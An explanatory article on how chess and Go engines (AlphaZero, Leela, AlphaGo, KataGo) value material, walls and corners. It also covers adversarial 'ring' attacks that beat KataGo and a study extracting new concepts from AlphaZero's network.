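AlphaZero then offered a pawn on f5, which Black couldn't take without losing the queen for a rook. Two moves later the pawn advanced to f6, where the pawn on e5 protected it. Mackenzie points out that White could instead have exchanged it on e6 and opened lines towards Black's king. Leaving the centre closed was stronger because it kept the bad bishop shut in. Black had almost no useful moves left, so AlphaZero had time to retreat its king and rook and let its queen cross to the other side of the board.

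White's gains came slowly. Stockfish managed to exchange queens on move 39, and White won a second pawn on move 42. White's king then advanced up the board, and Black resigned on move 52. By the textbook count, White was two points behind after move 31, one point behind after move 42, and only level when Black resigned. Mackenzie's explanation is that the shut-in bishop was worth about one pawn, not three.

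Mackenzie gave the position before the sacrifice to Rybka, an older engine with a hand-written evaluation. After searching 16 half-moves ahead, Rybka rated the position equal (0.00). Mackenzie then restarted it from a position further along the line, where it still showed equality at 14 half-moves but put White ahead by 0.40 pawns at 15. Rybka therefore needed to search about 31 half-moves past the sacrifice before its evaluation favoured White. Mackenzie guessed that Stockfish could not search that far in a minute.

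Even Rybka, an older engine, didn't evaluate White as losing. Its score of 0.00 means that it found enough compensation for the two points of material, or perhaps a forced draw, since Sadler and Regan remark on how often conventional engines return exactly 0.00. The engines disagreed about whether White was level or winning, a smaller difference than the point count suggests. There doesn't seem to be a published analysis of this sacrifice by a current engine.

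### What AlphaZero's evaluation was

Sadler and Regan print AlphaZero's numbers for "Exactly how to attack", a game from the second match. AlphaZero, playing White, had given up its g- and h-pawns and gained the bishop pair in return. After Black's 29th move it was two pawns behind. By the older formula that converts pawns into results, a side two pawns down scores about 24%. After examining 64 positions, AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 65.7%.

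The search at that point looked like this for four of White's moves:

| Move | Policy's probability | Expected score | Share of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 29.8% | 60.1% | 19.4% |
| Bishop to f3 | 18.8% | 64.5% | 13.4% |
| Pawn to c6 | 16.2% | 77.3% | 10.4% |
| Pawn to d5 | 10.2% | 87.1% | 7.5% |

The policy favoured the bishop moves, but the value network rated the pawn advance to d5 far higher. The advance offers Black another pawn and opens the diagonal from White's bishop on b2 to Black's knight on f6 and rook on g7. AlphaZero eventually played the advance and won. McGourty reports that Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in the game.

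The deficit was larger still in "Risky rooks", a 2017 game. AlphaZero, playing White, was already two pawns down when it gave up a rook for a knight on move 47, which put it four points behind on the textbook scale. But White's pawn on h6 and a rook on f6 kept Black's queen in the corner on h8. Not counting that queen, White had 21 points of material and Black had 16. On move 56 Stockfish gave up its queen for the rook, and it resigned four moves later.

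These two games support DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero's evaluation depends on context. A formula that gave Black's queen a fixed value could account for its bad position only by subtracting a penalty nearly as large as that value. Matthew Lai of DeepMind told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero can potentially give ideas such as mobility more influence in the positions where they matter, whereas a hand-written sum gives them the same low weight in every position.

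### Does AlphaZero value material less?

The evidence that material is worth less in general is much weaker. All ten games that DeepMind published in 2017 were wins, and Mackenzie assumes the team picked the best ten of the 28 wins. In 2018 DeepMind released 210 games, and Sadler chose the 20 that received the most attention. In the main match, 84% of the games ended in draws. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, writing for the Internet Chess Club (2018), found "mind-numbing maneuvers" in several of the games and much repetition.

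Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AlphaZero played with less material than its opponent. One could make a rough count from the 210 released games by finding the positions where one side was at least a pawn behind for several moves, as Kaufman did for human games. But AlphaZero was the stronger player and would often end up ahead in material because it was winning, so the count would have to separate the early part of each game from the rest. It would also have to include draws and losses, because a sacrifice that led to a draw is as much a sign of how AlphaZero valued material as one that won.

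The choice of opponent also affects how often sacrifices succeed. Stockfish allowed the bishop sacrifice on g6 only because its evaluation was too optimistic. If it had evaluated the position correctly, it would probably have avoided the sacrifice, and there would have been no brilliant game to publish. Matches against an engine with a hand-written evaluation therefore produce more successful sacrifices than matches between engines that evaluate positions equally well.

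Another error of the hand-written evaluation came up in a later engine final. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that in an opening where one side gives up its queen for several pieces, the older Stockfish always preferred the queen, although the pieces seemed objectively stronger, and it struggled with both colours. Stockfish has had a learned evaluation since 2020, and Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) credits this with making engines better at finding hidden defensive resources, so some of the sacrifices that beat Stockfish 8 might fail today.

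Kasparov's argument that a self-taught style reflects the truth has a further problem, because a program can play in much the same style without teaching itself. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations, the same one whose concepts Lomasov and colleagues later probed. Strong players who reviewed its games on Lichess found that it frequently gave up material for long-term gains and often sacrificed to expose the enemy king. They also said that its play didn't always match the objective evaluation. The style was still highly successful against people.

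The style was not new to people either. Benjamin wrote that grandmasters treat material as one of several features of a position and often sacrifice it for the initiative without expecting an immediate return. He thought AlphaZero took the same philosophy "several notches" further. Sadler and Regan also give historical parallels, including a 2007 game in which Magnus Carlsen pushed his h-pawn at Vasily Ivanchuk's king much as AlphaZero did.

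AlphaZero most likely adjusted the value of material to the position more than Stockfish 8 did. It seems unlikely to have valued material less in general, because its average piece values are close to the textbook ones or above them.

### Starting without a piece

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Nobody chooses when to sacrifice it, so such games avoid one source of bias in the AlphaZero collection. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who studied material imbalances in the 1990s, runs several versions of Leela that play odds games on Lichess. Some use networks that programmers trained specially for this, starting from standard Leela networks.

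*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* and the Leela team's reports cover hundreds of thousands of games, but the best evidence comes from matches against known players. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an early match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. The table adds three later results and gives time limits as minutes per player plus seconds per move.

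| Leela starts without | Time limit | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 + 10 | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
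| Queen, against a missing knight | 3 + 1 | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet (about a minute each) | Nakamura | Drawn match |

The slow games come from a November 2025 event described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Most of the players sat at real boards, and prize money encouraged them to play seriously. Leela played a rook down, at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once. Its results matched those of a player rated 2321, or 2417 counting only games against titled players.

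Winning with an extra rook was surprisingly hard. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, a Lichess measure based on Stockfish's evaluation of each move, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. The winners simplified into endgames, while the losers usually missed something in a complicated position or ran short of time.

Against the top grandmasters at blitz, the rook-odds version performed at 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Kaufman says that people usually play about 500 points better at the slow speed than at blitz, so the missing rook seems to have been a somewhat bigger handicap for Leela when its opponents had time to think. The comparison is rough, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

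Even one extra second per move can help a human against an engine that starts with less material. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 games against Leela, with Leela starting without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the results. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games against strong players, most of which were played with three minutes per side and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to win, so this gave them more than a minute extra in a typical win. Leela's performance fell by over 100 rating points, though by then many players also had more experience against it. After more than 400 games at the longer limit, Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, was the only player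 with a winning score.

The first move also matters more when a player is behind in material. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reported that an opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even against the queen-odds version of Leela when it had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. That gap of 160 points is twice the difference of about 80 points between White and Black that Kaufman estimated for ordinary master games in the 1990s.

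The figures for casual games on Lichess probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning consistently stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves quickly, and many opponents copy its pace and play worse than they would against a person. The Jerusalem event and the prize challenge avoid much of this bias because the players had a reason to try.

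### Choosing moves for a fallible opponent

A normal search is a poor guide for a side that starts a queen down. It assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, and against the best replies almost every move loses. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured the effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with normal search | Wins with search-contempt |
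|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With normal search, Leela did worse searching 20,000 positions than searching 800, because the deeper search found refutations of its own traps and so rejected the traps. Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits how well the search plays for the opponent. At each of the opponent's turns, the search works normally for a set number of visits, then fixes each reply's share of those visits and keeps sampling replies in the same proportions. On Leela's own turns, the search continues normally.

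Suppose a move allows three replies, after which Leela's expected score is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the search has visited them 4, 4 and 2 times when it reaches the limit. Search-contempt keeps those proportions, so the move's average stays at 0.5, whereas in a normal search the average would fall towards 0.1. If the opponent is a person who will usually miss the third reply, 0.5 is the better estimate.

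Kaufman (2024) made the same point in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, about a position from that match. Leela could either give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmate that began with a sacrifice. A perfect opponent would win in both cases. Kaufman preferred the move that allowed the mate, because even a grandmaster might well miss it, while almost any grandmaster would win with an extra rook.

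The sacrifices in odds games therefore differ in kind from AlphaZero's against Stockfish. In a post on Sadler's own site about a 2024 match against David Navara, Sadler observed that a side giving odds often has to make its position objectively worse, for example by sacrificing a couple more pawns, to create winning chances. Leela also tends to keep the position closed, so that the opponent can't see how to win without giving some material back. These choices make sense against people but would lose quickly to Stockfish.

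Extra material keeps most of its value only for a player who can exchange pieces and win the endgame. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, a player with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match against Leela, and a player with an extra knight needs about 2600. Both figures rise by about 100 points if the players have only 45 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move.

The results also led Kaufman to revise the values of the pieces at the start of the game. Taking the f-pawn as 1, he puts a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more and a queen at 8. He now regards 3-3-5-9 (knight, bishop, rook, queen) as endgame values. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024), an earlier guide, put the rook at 4.6 and the queen at 9. Kaufman's gap of about one pawn between rook and knight matches the 0.9 that Pav found when Stockfish played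 itself with pieces missing, but Pav put the queen at only 4.9 pawns. Part of the difference may come from the opponents, since Kaufman's figures are for a very strong player against weaker ones and Pav's are for two equal players.

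## How Go engines weigh corners, walls and the centre

In Go, where all stones have equal power, AlphaGo and human experts differed on how many secure points a wall or a foothold in the centre is worth. Four of AlphaGo's departures from custom show this difference. Its value network estimated only the chance of winning, so the explanations below come from people who studied the games afterwards.

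The games come from three versions of AlphaGo. One beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. A stronger one, under the name Master, played 60 online games against professionals around the start of 2017. Later in 2017, DeepMind published 50 games that a newer version had played against itself.

### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit. The opponent usually pushes along underneath, which earns points on the side, while the player on top builds a wall facing the centre.

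Players customarily made shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. An opponent pushing along the third line secures two points beneath each stone, and one pushing along the fourth secures three, so a fifth-line shoulder hit seemed to give too much away. According to Neuron Makers, Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, thought the move was probably a mistake.

AlphaGo won the game. The usual explanation for the move is that the stone both limited White's side and strengthened Black's hold on the centre, and that this was worth more than the points underneath. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The number presumably came from the policy network, which had started by imitating expert games. If so, the search chose the move because it rated the positions that followed highly, even though AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move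 almost no chance.

The 1 in 10,000 odds for move 37 measure how surprising the move was, not how good it was. DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game AlphaGo lost in the match. DeepMind's claim that move 37 "upended centuries of traditional wisdom" rests on one move in one game, which AlphaGo, the stronger player, might have won without it.

### Six stones on the second line

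Baker and Fan's article describes a game in which AlphaGo, again playing Black, placed six stones in a row along the second line on the right side. The stones gained about 4 points of territory but made White strong on the outside. Most players would have rejected the sequence at once because of the proverb about the second line.

Baker and Fan explain that the six stones of Black's crawl kept White's groups apart, and a wall is worth most when it works together with other friendly stones. AlphaGo then gradually reduced White's influence from the top and bottom of the board and won.

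In another example, AlphaGo did the reverse. White held three corners, while Black had little secure territory but had influence over most of the board. Earlier, AlphaGo had made an exchange that players would usually avoid because it definitely strengthened White's position and only possibly improved Black's prospects.

### The early 3-3 invasion

The invasion at the 3-3 point changed opening play more than any other AlphaGo idea. Suppose Black has a stone at D4, the 4-4 point in the lower left corner (letters number the columns from the left, and numbers count the rows from the bottom). White invades at C3. Black blocks at D3, White pushes to C4, and Black plays in front of it at C5. White goes around at B5, Black extends to C6, White pushes again to B6, and Black extends to C7. White has the corner, and Black has a wall facing the centre.

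In the textbook sequence, White then played D2, Black blocked at E2, White connected at C2, and Black protected the wall at F3. Lin (2017), in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, writes that everyone who had learned the joseki played these moves automatically. The exchange made the corner safe, but the stone at F3 gave Black a solid shape along the bottom, which is largely why teachers advised against the invasion in the opening.

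AlphaGo left out the last four moves of the 3-3 invasion sequence. White has the next turn whether or not they are played, so leaving them out avoids the damage they do to White without gaining a turn. *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a post on the strategy blog "resigning in sente", explains why White can do this. The corner can live without D2 and C2 if White answers any attack correctly, so Black gains little by playing there. Without F3, Black's wall has a weak point at D5, where White may later cut, and White can still slide in along the bottom. White uses the turn to play elsewhere, ideally where the stone also limits the wall's influence.

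According to Lin, the Chinese professional Li Zhe gave another reason, arguing that the invasion takes away the room the 4-4 stone needs to settle. Li showed this in an official game, invading on the seventh move and later placing a stone on the open side, where it partly attacked the wall. After a few more moves it was hard to tell which side was attacking. An opponent can attack a wall that has no base of its own.

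Redmond counted how often AlphaGo played the invasion early. According to AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), it did so in only two of the 60 Master games, but about 40 times in the 50 self-play games. The newer version would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting. Because AlphaGo played both sides of the self-play games, its rate there was about 0.4 per player per game, roughly twelve times the Master rate of one in 30.

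Such a large change between two versions suggests that AlphaGo rated the invasion more highly after further training. Some of the difference might come from the opponents, who could have left fewer corners open to the move. The newer version still used influence. In the game Redmond was discussing, which has three such invasions, Black built a large potential territory and chased a white group into it, starting a fight across the centre.

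### The new Magic Sword

The Magic Sword is a family of very complicated corner sequences that usually give one player the corner and the other the side. AlphaGo mostly followed modern joseki elsewhere, but here it often chose a different branch, letting the opponent shut it in and taking territory in exchange.

Most players wouldn't have considered this branch because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Baker and Fan argue that AlphaGo's follow-up shows the wall is less valuable than it looks. Its owner must either spend a move reinforcing it, which gives the other player a free move elsewhere, or leave it open to a possible attack. The same argument supports the 3-3 invasion.

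AlphaGo therefore didn't consistently prefer territory or influence. It let its opponent have walls for little in return on the second line, in the Magic Sword and in the corner invasion, but it played for the centre on move 37 and in the game where White held three corners. In all of these games, the value of the influence depended on whether the opponent could reduce or attack it. Strong players already taught this in principle, and DeepMind's hand-picked examples can't show how far AlphaGo's valuations differed from theirs.

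### How KataGo counts in points

KataGo, an open-source engine that David Wu began, can supply amounts. It learns from self-play, like AlphaZero, but Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, had its network predict several things about the end of the game besides the winner. One output gives the probability that each player will own each point on the board. Another gives a probability for every possible final margin. (KataGo also gets some help with tactics, because its inputs mark facts such as how many empty points adjoin a group.)

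During training, the error for ownership is

−(1.5/b²) · Σ o log ô

where b is the width of the board and the sum runs over every point and both players. Here o is 1 if the player owned the point at the end and 0 if not, and ô is the probability the network gave. If the network gave Black a 90% chance of owning a point and Black did own it, the point adds 0.11 to the sum. If White owned it, the point adds 2.3.

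Two smaller terms train the prediction of the margin. The first rewards a high probability for the exact result, and the second penalizes a near miss less than a wide one. If Black wins by 5 points, the second term counts an error of 1 if the network put all its probability on 6, and 15 if it put it all on 20.

Wu added ownership and score predictions to KataGo to speed up learning. Ownership shows directly which part of the board the program misjudged, which a loss alone does not. In test runs of about two days, KataGo was 190 rating points weaker without these predictions, and the complete version needed about 40% less training to reach the weaker version's level.

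The average final margin can still misstate how far behind a player is. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu described a position where a safe move loses by about 4 points, while a risky move occasionally wins but loses by 20 on average. KataGo would play the risky move, so the average would put it 20 points behind, although 4 more points would make the game even. For the same reason, passing on the first move appeared to lose 20 points instead of about 14. Wu proposed that the network predict the number of points that would make the game even, which KataGo calls the lead.

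KataGo's ownership predictions let a player estimate the value of a wall. According to KataGo's *Analysis Engine*, the program will report its prediction for every point on request. Suppose a black wall faces 20 empty points, and the network gives Black a 70% chance of owning each one. On average Black gets 14 of them and White gets 6, so the area is worth 8 points to Black, even though none of it is secure yet.

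Players also have rules for valuing walls. The forum discussion *Numerical evaluation theory of thickness* mentions a rule that counts three points for each unit of a wall's length. Such a rule has the same weakness as a fixed piece value in chess, because it gives a wall the same value whether it faces open space or a strong enemy group.

### What the corner invasion costs

The web page *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* lists the lead KataGo estimates for many opening positions, based on analysis one enthusiast ran on their computer. The table uses a komi of 6.5 points, and its "cost" values compare each position with the one before the last move.

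| Last move | KataGo's lead | Cost of the move |
|---|---|---|
| None (empty board) | White by 0.2 | |
| Black on the 4-4 point | White by 0.1 | 0 |
| Black on the 3-3 point | White by 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Black in the middle of a side, fourth line | White by 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Black on the centre point | White by 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Black on the 2-2 point | White by 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Black passes | White by 12.3 | 12.1 |
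| Black on the 4-4 point, then White invades at 3-3 | Black by 0.5 | 0.6 |

KataGo estimates that White's invasion on the second move loses 0.6 points and lowers White's chance of winning from 51% to 46.6%. With a komi of 0.5 the loss is 1.4 points, so the figures support only a rough estimate of about one point. Part of the loss comes from timing, since three corners are still empty and White would normally take one of them. Once all the corners have stones, the invasion competes only with smaller moves. Teachers had treated the invasion as a plain mistake, but KataGo rates it as a small one even at the worst possible moment.

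The same numbers give a rough value for the wall. Passing loses 12.1 points because it turns the advantage of having the next move into an equal disadvantage. Having the next move on a nearly empty board is therefore worth about half that, or roughly 6 points.

After the invasion, Black leads by 0.5 points with komi included, or 7 points on the board. In one of today's main lines, Black answers White's push by extending instead of turning in front of it, White makes a small jump along the side, and Black has the next move. Having the next move is worth about 6 of Black's 7 points, so the corner sequence itself accounts for about 1. If White's corner is worth 10 points, a made-up but reasonable figure, Black's wall is worth about 11.

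This calculation assumes that the line is the best play for both sides, and a one-point change in any input would change the answer by one point. It still shows the size of the disagreement, since the older teaching held that the wall was clearly worth more than the corner, while KataGo's numbers put the two nearly level. Some of the gap comes from better play by the invader and not from a new opinion of walls, because the calculation uses the improved invasion, which omits the four customary moves.

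The centre does worse when a player puts several stones there. Four black stones on the 4-4 points, the usual handicap for a weaker player, put Black 40.3 points ahead. A diamond of four stones in the middle of the board, the shape left after capturing one stone, puts Black only 21.2 points ahead. The "Great Wall", an opening where Black strings stones across the middle of the board, leaves Black 10.1 points behind. Professionals have won with such openings against strong opponents, so a ten-point deficit isn't decisive between people.

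Go Seigen, a leader of the 1930s movement that valued the centre more highly, played an opening on the 3-3 point, the 4-4 point and the centre. KataGo estimates that it is about one point behind the best openings. A first move in the centre loses 1.0 point, while a wasted move would lose 12. In the table, corners still rank above sides and sides above the centre, but for the first move the differences are smaller than one would expect from the proverbs.

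The enthusiast who ran the analysis trusts the order of the positions more than the exact numbers, and doubts that KataGo is reliable in the strangest positions. A Great Wall, for example, will rarely have come up in its self-play games.

### The corner and the rules

The preference for corners also depends on the scoring rules. Under an old Chinese rule, a player scores two points less for each living group, because the two eyes it needs don't count as territory. Wu, posting as lightvector, shared several KataGo games played under this rule in *Some more group tax games! ("ancient" rules)*. In these games KataGo took less territory and played more in the centre, and one game had no early 3-3 invasions.

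A player who invades a corner usually ends up with an extra small group, which is subject to the two-point tax. The ordinary invasion loses White about one point at worst, so the tax is large enough to change the choice. A few games are weak evidence of how often it would change, but they fit what Tomašev and colleagues found in chess, where a piece's value changed with the rules. The engines' preference for corners applies to modern Go, not to corners and walls in general.

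### What stronger networks kept

The early 3-3 invasion survived, and so did the idea of leaving out the customary exchanges, but opinions about the other side's replies changed. In the eight-move sequence above, Black extends along the third line after White goes around at B5. Players learned this from Master's games, but in the forum thread *Has AI taught us anything new recently?* players report that later engines, trained without human games, dropped it. According to resigning in sente, the extension has also largely disappeared from high-level openings. The sequence leaves Black with a wall that isn't very strong, and White gets the next move.

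Black now usually chooses one of two other plans. Black can turn again in front of White's stone at B5, which keeps the corner but gives White a strong shape outside and the next move. Or Black can play the calmer extension after White's push to C4, which gives Black the wall and, in the main line, the next move. The revised assessment is therefore worse for the player who builds the wall in the old way and better for the corner invasion.

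Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* says the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 played in a comfortably human style. It used established joseki and chose solid side extensions that today's engines rate as inefficient.

Some human habits did not change until some time after AlphaGo. Players used to regard an extension of five spaces along the side as natural. One contributor to the thread *Has AI taught us anything new recently?* noticed that AlphaGo's published opening tool already rated it poorly, but strong players were only convinced once they could check with their own engines. Others in the thread describe modern engines as quick to take territory and good at reducing a large potential area afterwards. These are players' accounts rather than a count, but they fit KataGo's low evaluations of the Great Wall and similar openings.

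The evaluations also settled an early worry about the 4-4 point. In May 2017, Lin reported that some players criticised the usual approach to a 4-4 stone and thought the invasion should be the first choice, but he judged it too early to discard the 4-4 point. KataGo now rates the 4-4 and 3-4 points as equal best first moves. In Wu's summary, the engines confirmed a number of old and modern human ideas and rejected just as many.

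### Rings of stones that look safe

Everything above relies on an engine's judgement of which groups are safe, because a wall that dies is a net loss. Since 2022, researchers have shown that this judgement can be completely wrong.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. Its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

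The first attacker that the team built won by a trick with the end of the game. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still matter, and trained a new attacker. The second one won on the board:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
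| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 positions per move. The attacker is a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacker beats KataGo. The attacker places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and it still rates itself likely to win many moves after the ring is beyond saving. When the attacker captures the ring, KataGo loses the game.

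Without further training, the same attacker also won some games against other strong engines. A human expert learned the manoeuvre and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs consistently. So the weakness lies in something the engines share, and the attacker's moves don't need to be precise.

### Three attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the problem. After each one they trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The results are for 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human:

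| Repair | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A transformer in place of the usual network | 78% |

KataGo's developers had made the first repair. From December 2022 they started a small share of the self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, it found a larger, more elongated ring that still beat the program. The 56% was measured against a network from May 2024, whose training already included positions from two of the team's newer attacks.

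In the second repair, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the result. After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier attacker, but the ninth, trained with about a quarter as much computing, still won 42% of its games. Another attacker, which had less than 5% of the program's training and had not seen any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the program searched 4,096, so the repair made attacks harder.

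Wu had suggested that KataGo's type of network might be the cause. It combined information from neighbouring points step by step, and it might have learned a local way of judging whether a group is alive that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached roughly the level of top professionals, but it was also vulnerable to the ring. At 512 positions per move, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never played against it before. This is evidence against Wu's suggestion, although a bigger or different transformer might do better.

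One attack that didn't use a ring got KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, as if it could recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier position then forbade the recapture, and a dead group came back to life. The attacker won 91% of its games against a December 2023 KataGo network that searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

Wu examined the network's output for these positions and explained the failure in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. The network's predictions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. The shape appears fairly often in normal games, where the rule makes no difference, so the network had apparently learned that the shape is harmless but not that the rule can make it dangerous.

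KataGo has improved a great deal since those tests. It moved to transformer networks in mid-2026, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses games, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in *Transformers are here*. Nobody seems to have published a test of ring attacks against the new networks. They may still be vulnerable, since the earlier transformer was, though it was far weaker than the current ones. A person can also beat KataGo without this attack, as Shin Jin-seo apparently did when he won a handicap match in 2026.

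### What a learned sense of safety leaves out

A Go beginner can learn that a group lives if it has two eyes, can make them, or can capture the stones around it first. This rule applies to a ring as much as to any other shape, which is why amateurs beat the attacker and can quickly learn to defend against it. KataGo's network was not given this rule. It learned to predict who would own each point from the positions in its own games, and nothing in training forces those predictions to follow from eyes and captures.

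Wu's explanation for the ring problem starts with how rare rings are in self-play. Fights where two groups race to capture each other vary enormously. The ring may be large or small, it may have an eye or none, and the group inside may be alive or dead. Ordinary races occur often enough for the network to learn them decently, but what it learns doesn't carry over well to rings. It therefore gets many cases wrong, including some that people find simple, and an attacker needs to find only one. This also explains why the repairs worked against known attacks but failed against new ones, which used rings that looked much like the old ones to a person but were unfamiliar to the network.

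*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested programs built to prove whether a group of stones lives. On two of seven problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun, the programs found answers that differed from the book's. They also misjudged rare patterns and tended to choose moves that only kept the group alive over moves that also gained more territory.

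Search only partly corrects this. Silver and colleagues had argued that averaging over many positions cancels a network's occasional errors, but that works only when some ratings are too high and others too low. When the network wrongly rates a ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, the average is wrong too, and only a search deep enough to reach the capture corrects it. That is probably why the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, while the two-stone trick, which is only two or three moves deep, became less effective as KataGo searched more.

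The failure casts little doubt on how engines value the 3-3 invasion. The resulting position is as common in self-play as any in Go, and many independently trained networks evaluate it similarly. An engine's evaluations are more doubtful in positions it seldom produces in self-play, including openings that people invent to test how it values the centre and any wall that bends round until it encloses an enemy group.

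## Finding new concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

Games and evaluations show which moves an engine chooses but not why, so players who study them usually explain the moves in terms they already know. Probing a network for mobility or king safety is also limited to known ideas, because the researcher picks the concept beforehand. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network without naming them in advance. They kept the ones that looked new and tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players.

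### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues treat human and machine knowledge of chess as partly overlapping, and they looked for the part found only in the machine. Their standard example is AlphaGo's move 37. They exclude strength that comes purely from calculating more positions, but the two are hard to separate in practice, since a person who could calculate as far as AlphaZero might find many of its moves without learning any new idea.

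To check whether AlphaZero might have concepts that humans lack, the researchers ran positions from its games and from grandmaster games through its network and measured the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the smallest number of patterns that can be scaled and added together to reproduce the activations for every position. In the last layer of the network's main part, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games, about 5% higher than the 7,857 for human games. In the policy layer, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games.

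AlphaZero's games might have a higher rank than human games in the network's later layers only because their positions are more varied. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw inputs have almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones. That only partly answers the objection, because the input lists which piece stands on which square, and its rank hardly reflects how the pieces combine. Unusual combinations could raise the rank in later layers even if the network had learned nothing that people don't know.

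### From lines of play to a direction

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a weighted sum of a layer's activations, like a probe. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a position scores higher for the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. A probe's weights come from labelled positions, but a new concept has no labels, so the researchers used AlphaZero's choices to find the weights.

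When AlphaZero searches, it ends up with a line of play it prefers and others it has explored and rated lower. The method assumes that the preferred line contains more of something, and looks for weights v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t half-moves along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the activations at the same depth along a worse one. Among all the sets of weights that satisfy these inequalities, the method picks the one that minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which leaves most weights at zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that is better than all nearby ones is also the best overall.

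Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has three activations, and that their values on the preferred line minus those on the worse line are (2, 1, 0) after one half-move, (1, −0.5, 0.5) after two and (2, 0, −1) after three. The concept's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and it must be at least 1 higher on the preferred line each time. Without this margin, weights of zero would work. The weights with the smallest total absolute value that meet the requirement are (1, 0, 0), which give score differences of 2, 1 and 2. The concept is then the first activation alone, the only one that was higher on the preferred line at every step.

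For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues dropped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. To narrow down the possible weights, they also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off one or more moves later.

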